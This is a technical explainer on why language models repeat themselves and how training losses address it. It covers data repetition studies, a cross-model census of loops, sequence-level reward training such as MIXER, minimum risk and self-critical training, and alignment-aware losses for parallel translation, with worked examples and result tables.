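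Repeating documents in the training data harmed copying more than it harmed the prediction of new text. When repeated documents made up 3% of the training tokens and were repeated the most harmful number of times, models predicted new text only as well as models 1.15 times smaller. On a paragraph of *Harry Potter* copied 11 times, they did only as well as models three times smaller. Their induction heads also became weaker. In the worst-affected two-layer models, further copies of the paragraph did not make it easier to predict, so the self-reinforcement effect had disappeared.

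Hernandez and colleagues did not measure loops, although *Circular Reasoning* cites their study as evidence that duplicated data cause them and credits it with the "repetition in, repetition out" principle. A model that is worse at copying should, if anything, be less likely to sustain a loop. Removing duplicate documents may improve a model without making it less repetitive.

The overall damage from repeated training text does not depend on any special feature of language models. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, confirmed that this damage peaks at an intermediate number of repeats. At that peak, a 344-million-parameter model did only as well as one trained on text without repeats using two thirds of the computing power. They found the same peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads, when the regression could use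 only some of the relevant variables.

### Seventeen models compared

The training text alone may not determine whether a model loops, because some networks learn to copy more easily than others. *Repeat After Me* (2024) reports that Mamba, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, needed ten times as many examples as a transformer to learn to copy short strings. The LSTM, an older kind of network, needed 100 times as many.

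*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, a September 2026 study by the independent researcher Nicolás Vera Zúñiga, compares 17 existing models. Each test starts with two random tokens. The model supplies the most probable next token, and the program then keeps only the last two tokens and asks again. After 96 such starts, Vera Zúñiga counted how many had ended in a single token repeating forever. Four of the models were similar in size and learned from the same collection of text, The Pile:

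| Model | Type of network | Starts that ended in one repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Transformer | 43% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | Transformer | 5% |
| RWKV, 169 million | Recurrent | 0% |
| Mamba, 130 million | State-space | 0% |

The difference persisted at other model sizes. The share was at least 36% in all four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and at most 5% in all three GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, so the type of network can't explain the difference. The two larger GPT-Neo models reached the newline token from more than half of the starts, but they almost never stayed on it.

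Vera Zúñiga also tested whether the tokens where models end up have high inflow. In 12 of 13 models, the most common endpoint was in the top tenth of tokens for inflow, but that was because it was a frequent token. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one model.

These results show that neither the text nor the model's size determines this behavior, but they do not identify what does. The models also differed in their tokenizers, the order of their training data and other settings. The study is observational, so, as its sole author, Vera Zúñiga, acknowledges, it can't refute experiments that changed the training. Its measure is also far from ordinary writing because the models could use only the last two tokens. When they could use the last 16, the share of starts ending in one repeated token fell to zero in four of six models. Nobody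 has established how the measure relates to loops in longer texts.

Vera Zúñiga also compared a Pythia model with a version trained on The Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The shares were similar, at 46% and 43%. This is weak evidence about whether the data causes repetition, because the second model's training went through the smaller dataset about one and a half times, repeating many documents.

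### An experiment to separate the causes

The three explanations are largely compatible. People repeat names and phrases, so a model can lower its cross-entropy loss by copying, and training builds circuits that copy. Greedy decoding or a step that is hard to learn can then start a loop that these circuits sustain. The explanations conflict when researchers call one fundamental, as Li and colleagues do with the data.

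To separate them, researchers could train models from scratch on every combination of:

- two sets of texts, one with many repeated phrases and one with few, matched in subject and length;
- two strictly proper losses, such as cross-entropy and the Brier score;
- two types of network, such as a transformer and a state-space model.

This gives eight combinations, each of which would need several training runs with the same tokenizer and amount of training. An artificial language would be best, because its true probabilities are known. Researchers could then calculate how often a perfect model would repeat itself under each decoding method and count only the repetition above that rate.

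If the excess repetition depended only on the training text, the data would be the cause. If it changed with the loss while the text and network stayed the same, cross-entropy would be contributing to it, and if it differed between networks, their design would be contributing too. The factors could also interact. For example, repetitive text might produce loops only in networks that easily learn to copy.

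## Training on a score for the whole sentence

A sequence-level loss scores the whole output, unlike cross-entropy, the Brier score and most repetition penalties, which score a text one token at a time. During training, the model writes a complete text (a rollout), a program scores it, and the update raises the probability of outputs that score well. The score is often the metric researchers use to test the model, such as BLEU.

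Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave two reasons for training on a score for the whole sentence. The model learns from contexts it has written itself, which addresses exposure bias, and it learns to improve the score that researchers report, such as BLEU. BLEU can't directly replace cross-entropy because it depends only on which words the model picks. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves those words the same, so the score doesn't indicate how to adjust the network. The average score over everything the model might write does change with the probabilities, so the network can be trained on that instead.

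### The expected reward

Let r(Y) be the score, or reward, of an output Y. The expected reward is

J = sum over all outputs Y of P(Y | X) × r(Y)

and the loss is −J. Each r(Y) is a fixed number, but J changes smoothly as the model moves probability from one output to another.

A model maximizes expected reward by putting all its probability on the output that scores best on average. In the earlier example, human writers continue with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. Suppose the reward is 1 for matching the writer's word and 0 otherwise. A model that gives A a probability of p then has an expected reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.6. Expected reward is not a strictly proper objective, because maximizing it does not teach the model how often people write each output.

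The sum has far too many terms to calculate, but an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates its slope from samples. Write ∇ for the slope with respect to the network's parameters. Since ∇ log P equals ∇P divided by P,

∇J = sum of r(Y) × ∇P(Y | X)

= sum of P(Y | X) × r(Y) × ∇ log P(Y | X)

= average of r(Y) × ∇ log P(Y | X) over outputs drawn from the model

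The training program can therefore sample a sentence, score it, and change the parameters to make that sentence more probable. The size of the change is proportional to the reward. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this is almost the cross-entropy update, with the sampled sentence in place of the reference.

### One update, with and without a baseline

Suppose that a model can write only three sentences and chooses among them with a softmax. The training program draws the first two sentences in the table once each. A sampled sentence with reward r and probability p receives an upward push of r(1 − p), and every other sentence receives a downward push of r times its own probability. These are the averages over the two samples, next to the exact slope of J:

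| Sentence | Probability | Reward | Push | Push with a baseline of 0.6 | Exact slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I must get up now | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.28 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| I must get get up | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| I have to get up | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.18 | 0.00 | +0.06 |

Without a baseline, "I have to get up" loses probability only because the program did not draw it, even though it is as good as the first sentence. If the program had drawn "I must get get up" both times, that faulty sentence would have received an upward push of 0.20. Any positive reward makes the sampled sentence more probable, however bad it is, and only averaging over many samples corrects this.

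A baseline is a number that the program subtracts from every reward. Sentences that score above the baseline gain probability, and those that score below it lose probability. With a baseline of 0.6, which is the expected reward in this example, drawing the faulty sentence twice gives it a push of −0.10. The average update stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled sentence. A baseline b changes the average by b times the sum of ∇P(Y | X) over all sentences Y, and this sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

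A second source of noise remains. Shao and colleagues note that every word in the sentence receives the same reward, although a bad translation often has errors in only a few places. The update for "I must get get up" lowers the probability of "I" and "must" as well as the second "get".

### Why training starts with cross-entropy

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word sentences, so a network with random parameters would almost never generate one that gets a useful reward. If every sample scores zero, the update is also zero. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from a random start within a reasonable time.

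Cross-entropy training produces a starting model that training on a whole-sentence score can then improve. In the same study, a good language model had a perplexity of about 50, compared with about 10,000 for an untrained one.

Their method, MIXER, moves gradually from one loss to the other:

1. Train the model with cross-entropy on complete reference texts.
2. Keep cross-entropy for all but the last two or three words of each text. Let the model write those words itself, score the result and apply REINFORCE to them.
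3. Let the model write another two or three words at the end of each text, and repeat until it writes the entire text.

The baseline comes from a small linear model that predicts the reward from the network's internal state at each word. The rewards were BLEU for translation and captions, and ROUGE-2 for news headlines. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output. With greedy decoding, the scores were:

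| Task | Cross-entropy | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

Scheduled sampling, which keeps the token-level loss, achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain in translation, so much of that gain may have come from practice on imperfect contexts rather than from the sentence score. Scheduled sampling did not help with headlines. It can also train the model to repeat words, as Ranzato and colleagues note, because the targets still follow the reference when the model's own words do not. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has already written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again.

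### Scoring many candidates at once

MIXER draws one output for each training example. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, reduced the noise by drawing up to 100 candidate translations and comparing them with each other. Their loss is

Risk = sum over the candidates Y of Q(Y) × Δ(Y)

Here Δ(Y) is the candidate's cost, in most of their tests minus its BLEU score, and Q(Y) is its share of the probability among the candidates:

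Q(Y) = P(Y | X)^α / (sum of P(Y′ | X)^α over all candidates Y′)

The exponent α matters because the probabilities of whole sentences differ enormously. A sentence with a log-probability of −10 is almost 500 million times as likely as one with −30. With α at 1, it would get practically all the weight. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.005, which gives the two sentences weights of 0.52 and 0.48. With α at 0.1, translation quality dropped sharply.

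Shen and colleagues started from a model trained with cross-entropy and then applied minimum risk training. On five Chinese–English test sets, BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points. The gains were much smaller for English–French (29.88 to 31.30) and English–German (16.45 to 18.02). They suggest this is because the Chinese data had four reference translations per sentence and because Chinese is less closely related to English than French and German are. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and cross-entropy in about 23%.

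In one example, the source sentence describes a delegation with a Chinese expert and two assistants from the US Senate. The cross-entropy model wrote "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", which repeats "assistant" and omits the Senate. After minimum risk training, it wrote "two senate foreign policy assistants".

### The model's own best attempt as the baseline

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, returned to a single sample but used a better baseline. For each photograph, the model writes one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding. The update multiplies ∇ log P of the sampled caption by

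r(sampled caption) − r(greedy caption)

A sampled caption therefore gains probability only if it beats the caption the model would produce in actual use. No second network has to learn to predict rewards. The reward was CIDEr, a score that compares a caption with several human ones. For the simplest of their networks, the results were:

| Training and decoding | CIDEr | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, greedy | 90.9 | 28.6 |
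| Cross-entropy, beam search | 94.0 | 29.6 |
| MIXER without a baseline, greedy | 101.9 | 30.9 |
| MIXER, greedy | 104.9 | 31.7 |
| Self-critical training, greedy | 106.3 | 31.9 |

Most of the gain came from training on the score, and the choice of baseline added about four CIDEr points. Beam search no longer helped this network after self-critical training, perhaps because the training had already concentrated probability on the captions that greedy decoding finds.

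Rennie and colleagues also tested their models on photographs of objects in unusual places. For a boat among buildings, their strongest cross-entropy model wrote "a blue of a building with a blue and blue umbrella". After self-critical training, it wrote "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". A weaker network, also trained on CIDEr, still repeated "building" when it described the same picture as "a scooter parked in front of a building with a building".

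Later work kept the method and changed the baseline. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reports better results with a different baseline, without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still trains with cross-entropy first and then on CIDEr, using the mean reward of several captions as the baseline.

### Comparing the losses on a strong model

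These studies used different networks, so their gains are hard to compare. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, tested several losses on one network, using the German–English task from the MIXER study. For each source sentence, the model produced 16 candidates by beam search. All the sequence-level losses in the table also included some label-smoothed cross-entropy:

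| Loss | What it encourages | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A high probability for each reference token | 31.78 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | The same, with a small share for every other token | 32.23 |
| Max-margin | A lead for the best candidate over the model's favorite | 32.55 |
| Multi-margin | A lead for the best candidate over every other | 32.59 |
| Sequence likelihood | A high probability for the best candidate relative to the rest | 32.68 |
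| Softmax-margin | The same, with extra weight on avoiding bad candidates | 32.71 |
| Expected risk | More probability for all candidates with high BLEU | 32.84 |

Every sequence-level loss beat both token-level ones, but the best gain over label smoothing was only 0.61 points. When Edunov and colleagues applied expected risk to a weaker network, the score rose by 2.75 points, from 23.93 to 26.68. On a much larger English–French dataset, the gain was 0.37 points with the original network and 0.2 with an improved one. Sequence-level training seems to help less when the cross-entropy model is already good.

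Cross-entropy remained useful after the initial training. In a test with five candidates, combining it with expected risk scored 32.85, compared with 32.45 for expected risk alone. Expected risk also helped more when the initial model had been trained with label smoothing, adding 0.64 points rather than 0.33. Edunov and colleagues think this is because label smoothing leaves a less concentrated distribution, which gives later training more room to improve the model.

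Edunov and colleagues also found that adding the reference translation to each set of candidates, as Shen and colleagues had done, can make training unstable. The loss depends only on the candidates' relative probabilities, so a model can lower it by making almost everything improbable, as long as the reference stays slightly more probable than the other candidates. Such a model generates poor text.

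Generating new candidates at every step was slow. Preparing them in advance made training 26 times as fast but lowered BLEU from 32.85 to 32.44.

### Does the reward cause the improvement?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, question whether models learn much from the reward. They trained a German–English model with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, and the score rose to 30.72.

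One explanation is that training on a whole-sentence score sharpens the next-token distribution. Suppose the model's top token has a probability of 0.9 and every token receives a reward of 1. The top token gets an upward push of 0.1 in 90% of draws and a downward push of 0.9 in the other 10%. These pushes average to zero, but training visits most contexts only a few times. After three draws, the top token has received only upward pushes in 73% of such contexts. In the translation model, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82 during training with the real reward.

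Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of about 30,000, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The simulation gave a reward of 2 for the right token, 1 for the ten initially most probable tokens, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the right token the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps, because the model almost never sampled it. In the real model, when the right token was not ranked first, it was fourth or lower about half the time.

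Minimum risk training had similar limits in the simulation, although it sharpened the distribution less. Choshen and colleagues also prove that the method does not maximize the expected reward. In their counterexample, a single parameter controls the probabilities of three outputs. The expected reward is highest when the parameter is 0.25, but minimum risk training settles at about 0.295.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested the sharpening explanation by varying the temperature during training, which made the distribution more or less concentrated. BLEU gains did not depend on increased concentration, whether the text resembled the original training data or came from a new domain. For example, rescaling the rewards improved BLEU but sharpened the distribution no more than ordinary training did.

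Both results can be right. A constant reward can produce a gain of 0.4 points even though it carries no information about quality, so researchers need this control before they attribute a small gain to the reward. The reply shows that sharpening does not explain all gains. Uniform sharpening also cannot explain better greedy outputs, because it leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. The simulation also shows that a model can learn only from outputs it sometimes produces, which is a reason to begin with cross-entropy.

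### Higher scores and worse text

A model trained on a score learns whatever raises that score, even if it makes the text worse. When Rennie and colleagues used METEOR as the reward for captions, METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but two other measures of caption quality fell, CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5 and BLEU from 28.6 to 25.3.

Summaries show the same effect. In the headline task, Ranzato and colleagues' model had a BLEU score of 8.16 after cross-entropy training but 5.80 after training on ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. Edunov and colleagues trained a summarizer on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. Its ROUGE-1 score rose from 36.53 to 36.96 but its ROUGE-2 score fell from 18.10 to 17.61, which means its summaries had more of the right words but fewer of the right word pairs.

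A model with a higher score can also produce false statements. One article in Ranzato and colleagues' test reported that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which states the article's condition as a fact. The other models' headlines for this article were faulty too.

Shirai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) measured repetition directly in *Neural Text Generation with Artificial Negative Examples*. They first used GLEU as the reward, a variant of BLEU that also measures how much of the reference the output covers. On a standard set of captions, training with GLEU improved the usual scores but made the model repeat itself more.

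They then designed a reward against repetition. They took human captions and inserted extra copies of a phrase. In their illustration, a damaged proverb begins "A man is known by the company by the company he keeps". A second network learned to distinguish the damaged sentences from the originals, which it did with 99% accuracy on these captions. Its judgment then served as a reward for the caption model. The repetition score below counts repeated words and phrases that go beyond those in the reference:

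| Training | Repetition | BLEU | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.42 | 25.69 | 82.77 |
| GLEU reward | 10.65 | 28.06 | 87.87 |
| Repetition reward | 6.51 | 26.54 | 83.06 |
| Both rewards | 7.96 | 28.74 | 89.11 |

Combining the rewards kept the gain in quality and removed most of the added repetition. On a smaller caption dataset, however, the GLEU reward reduced repetition from 9.25 to 5.65.

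To discourage missing words, Shirai and colleagues built a similar reward by deleting phrases from human sentences. The reward reduced omissions in translation but did not clearly help with captions. The second network was less accurate at detecting missing words (73% to 87%) than repeated ones.

Researchers can also use this weakness to test the scores themselves, because a score has a flaw if training on it leads a model to produce bad text. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses minimum risk training to look for such flaws in translation metrics.

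### Reading drawings of molecules

Sequence-level training suits tasks in which a program can check the whole answer. *COMO* (Lyu and Ke, 2026) uses minimum risk training for a system that reads drawings of molecules in patents and scientific articles and writes each molecule as a line of text in SMILES notation. One misplaced parenthesis can make the text chemically meaningless, but cross-entropy counts it as a single wrong token.

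The reward for each output has three parts:

- 0.1 if the text describes a chemically valid molecule;
- up to 0.5 for similarity to the correct molecule, if the text is valid;
- 0.4 for an exact match.

A valid answer with a similarity of 0.8 therefore scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The model trains with cross-entropy alone for the first five of its 30 rounds, because an untrained network would write only invalid text and score zero. It then alternates between cross-entropy and minimum risk, drawing 32 candidates for each image in the minimum risk steps. Lyu and Ke observed that the correct molecule was often among the samples even when greedy decoding got it wrong. Choshen and colleagues would expect such training to work in this situation.

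These are the shares of molecules that the system read exactly right:

| Training | Computer-drawn images | Japanese patents | Chemistry journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.5% | 71.0% | 75.8% |
| Cross-entropy with additional molecules | 98.5% | 72.6% | 77.6% |
| Cross-entropy and minimum risk | 98.8% | 89.1% | 88.2% |

The minimum risk steps used 83,000 additional images from real documents. Lyu and Ke included the second row to show that the gain came from the loss and not from the additional data. But cross-entropy training in this system needs the position of every atom, which the real images lacked, so the model in that row was trained on clean computer drawings of the same molecules instead. Some of the gain on patents and journals may therefore come from training on scanned documents. Minimum risk training still has the advantage that it can learn from such images, since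 its reward requires only the correct final answer.

Continuing cross-entropy training alongside the minimum risk loss worked better than stopping it. When Lyu and Ke completed cross-entropy training first and then used minimum risk alone, accuracy was 84.9% on the patents and 79.8% on the journals. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Adding the minimum risk steps tripled the time for each round of training, from about 1.5 to 4.5 hours, but the finished system processes images as quickly as one trained only with cross-entropy.

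## Training losses for models that write all words at once

Cross-entropy treats a correct word in the wrong position as an error, so a parallel model learns to spread a word's probability across neighboring positions. A loss can allow for shifts in position by first matching each reference word to a prediction.

### Matching words in order

Ghazvininejad and colleagues, who measured this hedging, designed a loss called aligned cross-entropy (AXE) that removes the reason for it. AXE matches the reference words, in order, to the model's predictions in the way that gives the lowest loss. The model can also predict a blank, which disappears from the finished text.

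A program finds the best match by dynamic programming, which builds it up from matches between shorter pieces. Let A(i, j) be the lowest loss for matching the first i reference words to the first j predictions, starting from A(0, 0) = 0. Each entry is the smallest of three numbers:

- A(i − 1, j − 1) − log pⱼ(yᵢ), which matches word i to prediction j;
- A(i, j − 1) − log pⱼ(blank), which skips prediction j;
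- A(i − 1, j) − δ log pⱼ(yᵢ), which assigns word i to a prediction that already has a word.

The third option amounts to leaving word i out, since a prediction can produce only one word, and δ sets the size of the penalty for this. The last entry in the table is the loss for the whole sentence.

Suppose the reference is "it tastes pretty good though" and the model's top words are "but it tastes pretty good". In each position, the model gives its top word a probability of 0.5, the blank 0.1 and any other reference word 0.01. With δ at 1, the losses in nats are:

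| Reference word | Position under cross-entropy | Cost | Position under AXE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (blank) | – | – | 1 | 2.3 |
| it | 1 | 4.6 | 2 | 0.7 |
| tastes | 2 | 4.6 | 3 | 0.7 |
| pretty | 3 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.7 |
| good | 4 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.7 |
| though | 5 | 4.6 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Total | | 23.0 | | 9.7 |

Cross-entropy treats all five words as errors. AXE charges heavily only for the two real mistakes, the extra "but" and the missing "though".

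AXE reduced the share of repeated tokens from 16.72% to 1.41% in English-to-German translation and from 12.31% to 1.03% in German-to-English. BLEU rose from 18.05 to 23.53 in the first direction and from 21.83 to 27.90 in the second. Training took about 1.2 times as long, and the trained model ran at the same speed. An AXE model trained on human translations scored 20.40 BLEU from English to German, higher than the cross-entropy model trained on a teacher model's simplified translations.

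When Ghazvininejad and colleagues raised δ, which sets the penalty for leaving out reference words, from 1 to 5, the share of reference words that the matching left out fell from 17.57% to 7.40%. BLEU on their English–German development data rose from 22.60 to 23.13.

AXE helps when a model predicts the right words in the wrong positions, but it helps little in choosing between "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank", which have no words in common.

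### Blanks and merged repeats

Speech recognition researchers had already developed a loss for outputs whose timing is uncertain, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Libovický and Helcl applied it to parallel translation in *End-to-End Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation with Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2018). The model has more output positions than it needs, often two or three for each source token, and fills each position with a word or a blank. A fixed rule then merges identical neighbors and deletes the blanks. In one example from *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation with Latent Alignments* (2020), the raw output begins "Another _ _ _ particularly _ important _ factor", where each underscore is a blank.

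Many raw outputs produce the same text. With four positions, for example, there are 15 ways to write "thank you", including "_ thank thank you" and "thank _ you _". CTC adds up the probabilities of all these outputs, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the total. AXE uses only the best match.

A small example shows what this does to hedging. Suppose a model has three positions for the phrase "get up" and is unsure where the words go:

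| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | "get" 0.5, blank 0.5 | "get" 0.5, "up" 0.5 | "up" 0.5, blank 0.5 |

Of the eight equally likely raw outputs, four become "get up" (including "get get up" and "get up up"), two become "get", and two become "up". Merging removes every repeat, but half of the outputs still lack a word. It also removes legitimate repeats, as in "had had", unless the model puts a blank between them.

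In the comparison by Schmidt and colleagues, switching to CTC improved quality more than any other technique. It raised the BLEU score of a plain parallel model from 21.2 to 25.5 for English to German and from 26.7 to 29.8 for German to English. CTC helps partly because the model doesn't have to predict the length of the translation in advance.

### Losses that allow words or phrases to move

Unlike AXE and CTC, the order-agnostic cross-entropy that Du, Tu and Jiang proposed in 2021 does not require the reference words to stay in order. *ngram-OAXE* (2022) defines this loss as the lowest cross-entropy over all possible orderings of the reference words. Five different words have 120 orderings, but a standard matching algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

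This loss also gives full credit to a scrambled sentence. Developers therefore start with ordinary cross-entropy, which teaches the model a sensible word order, and switch to the new loss later. Huang and colleagues explain that in a well-trained model, the ordering with the lowest loss should already be close to the real one.

Zhang and colleagues tested which kinds of variation each loss tolerates. They built artificial languages in which they could separately vary the order of subject and verb phrase, the place of an adverb, and the presence of optional words. The order-agnostic loss did best when whole phrases changed places, and CTC did best with the smaller variations. AXE was never the best. They then trained models on Russian sentences, sorted by whether the subject or the verb came first:

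| Share of sentences with the verb first | BLEU, CTC | BLEU, order-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.7 | 16.5 |
| 25% | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| 50% | 16.8 | 17.3 |

The differences are small, but they follow the pattern from the artificial languages. Zhang and colleagues then combined the two losses because real text contains both kinds of variation.

Phrases can also move as units. The edit-invariant sequence loss (EISL), which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Take It Literally*, introduced, takes each short run of words in the reference and calculates its probability at every position in the output. For one such run, the loss is

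−[sum over positions of weight × log(probability of the run at that position)]

EISL gives the most weight to the positions where a run of reference words is already most probable, so the model learns to put the run in one place. Without these weights, training would push the run towards every position equally, and the model would collapse. If the run is the entire reference, it has only one possible position, and EISL becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

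EISL raised a plain parallel model's English–German BLEU score from 17.9 to 22.2 when the model was trained on a teacher model's translations, and from 9.12 to 15.46 when it was trained on human ones. With the network that Ghazvininejad and colleagues had used, EISL reached 24.17, slightly above AXE. Its advantage over cross-entropy faded when the model revised its output over several passes.

Liu and colleagues also trained a left-to-right model on translations they had damaged by shuffling, repeating and blanking out words. When each type of damage affected more than about 30% of the words, cross-entropy training failed completely, while training with EISL still produced good translations. Cross-entropy trains a model to copy errors in the reference, including repeated words.

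### A separate reward for each word

Shao and colleagues trained parallel models on a score for the whole sentence. REINFORCE gives every word in a sampled sentence the same reward, but a parallel model chooses its words independently, so the slope of the expected reward J splits into separate terms:

∇J = sum over positions t and words w of ∇pₜ(w) × rₜ(w)

rₜ(w) is the average reward of sentences with word w in position t and all other words sampled from the model. The training program estimates it by fixing w in that position, sampling the other words ten times and averaging the rewards.

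The earlier example of three translations, in which the model's most likely output was "I must get get up", shows the effect. Suppose the reference is "I must get up now" and the reward is the share of its four word pairs that appear in the output. The rewards for the fourth position are then:

| Word in the fourth position | Current probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| get | 0.6 | 0.29 |
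| up | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Any word not in the reference | 0 | 0.14 |

"Get" is more probable, but "up" receives a higher reward, so training shifts probability towards "up". The model needs this shift to write the correct sentence.

The last row of the table also makes a shortcut possible. Scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count matches with the reference, so all words that are not in the reference earn the same reward in a given position. For a reference of 25 different words, the program has to estimate only 26 rewards per position, even though the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. It can then sum over the entire vocabulary instead of sampling a word from it, so the only remaining noise comes from estimating the average rewards.

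Shao and colleagues call this method Traverse-Ref. It is slow because each position needs hundreds of sampled sentences. Processing 64,000 tokens took 63.2 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for cross-entropy and 2.2 seconds for plain REINFORCE.

### Counting word pairs

Their second method needs no sampling. It compares how often each short run of words should occur in the model's output with how often it occurs in the reference. They call this the bag-of-n-grams loss, where an n-gram is a run of n words. For pairs, the expected count is

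count(a b) = p₁(a) p₂(b) + p₂(a) p₃(b) + p₃(a) p₄(b) + …

This calculation is exact for a parallel model. For a left-to-right model, it would have to cover every possible beginning of the sentence. In the example, "get up" can occur in positions 3 and 4 or in positions 4 and 5, so its expected count is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. "Get get" can occur only in positions 3 and 4, so its expected count is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

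For each pair in the reference, the program takes the smaller of the expected count and the reference's count. It adds these up to get the number of matches, and the loss is

Loss = 1 − matches / (number of pairs in the sentence)

For "I must get up now", the matches are 0.40 for "I must", 0.16 for "must get", 0.52 for "get up" and 0.16 for "up now". They total 1.24 out of a possible 4, so the loss is 1 − 1.24/4 = 0.69. A pair such as "get get" adds nothing to the total and uses up probability that could have produced a match, and a second copy of a correct pair adds nothing either.

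This loss favors a model that commits itself, such as the earlier one that gives 0.9 to each of the last four words of "I must get up now". Averaged over the three translations, the two losses rank that model and the hedging one in opposite orders:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Bag of word pairs | Top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 3.52 | 0.71 | I must get get up |
| Committed | 6.53 | 0.53 | I must get up now |

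Like expected reward, the bag-of-n-grams loss is therefore not strictly proper. But it produces a model that writes one translation correctly, so it is a good choice if the user wants only one.

### Three stages of training

Shao and colleagues combined the methods in order of cost. For English–German, they trained with cross-entropy for 300,000 steps, with the bag of word pairs for 3,000, and with Traverse-Ref for 300. The reward in the last stage was ROUGE-2. All models learned from a teacher's translations:

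| Training after cross-entropy | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.51 | 24.47 |
| REINFORCE with one reward per sentence | 23.23 | 27.59 |
| A separate reward for each position | 23.76 | 28.08 |
| The same, calculated exactly for the five likeliest words | 24.68 | 29.05 |
| Traverse-Ref | 25.15 | 29.50 |
| Bag of single words | 24.75 | 29.41 |
| Bag of word pairs | 25.28 | 29.66 |
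| Bag of word pairs, then Traverse-Ref | 25.54 | 29.91 |
| Left-to-right model | 27.42 | 31.63 |

The parallel models were 15.6 times as fast as the left-to-right one. Even plain REINFORCE gained more than three points, compared with the 0.4 points that Choshen and colleagues obtained in a left-to-right model with a reward that carried no information. Each reduction in noise increased the gain, even with the same reward. The bag of word pairs did slightly better than Traverse-Ref with about a ninth of the computation per token.

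The output also became less repetitive. After all three stages, the model translated the sentence about cancers as "There are cancers that are aggressive and others that indolent." The repeats are gone, but "are" is still missing before "indolent". In a longer sentence about Oxford, the cross-entropy model wrote "Oxford Oxford Oxford university university university". The retrained model wrote "a university" but later repeated "continues".

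### How well each loss tracks quality

To check whether a lower loss means a better translation, Shao and colleagues calculated both losses for 3,000 sentences and compared them with the GLEU scores of the cross-entropy model's translations, since GLEU works better than BLEU on single sentences. The correlations, ignoring their sign, were:

| Loss | All sentences | Shorter half | Longer half |
|---|---|---|---|
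| Cross-entropy | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Bag of word pairs | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Cross-entropy does worst on long sentences. This agrees with the BLEU scores, which dropped quickly with length for the cross-entropy model but stayed stable after the new training.

However, the comparison favors the new loss because GLEU, like the loss, counts runs of words shared with the reference. In a separate test on 560 translations with human ratings, GLEU and ROUGE-2 each had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ratings, and BLEU had 0.39, so a loss that closely tracks GLEU can still leave out much of what people care about in a translation.

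### A graph in place of a row of positions

All of these losses leave the model choosing its words independently. *Directed Acyclic Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the model's output to a graph, with several times as many vertices as the source has tokens (eight times in the main tests). Each vertex has its own probability distribution over words and a probability for each of its links to later vertices. A translation is a path through the graph.

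For "Thank you", the graph could have separate vertices for "Danke", "schön", "Vielen" and "Dank". The start leads to "Danke" or "Vielen" with a probability of 0.5 each, "Danke" leads only to "schön", and "Vielen" leads only to "Dank". The model can then represent both translations without allowing "Danke Dank". The total correlation C, described earlier as the limit on parallel models, no longer applies because it assumes a separate choice at every position.

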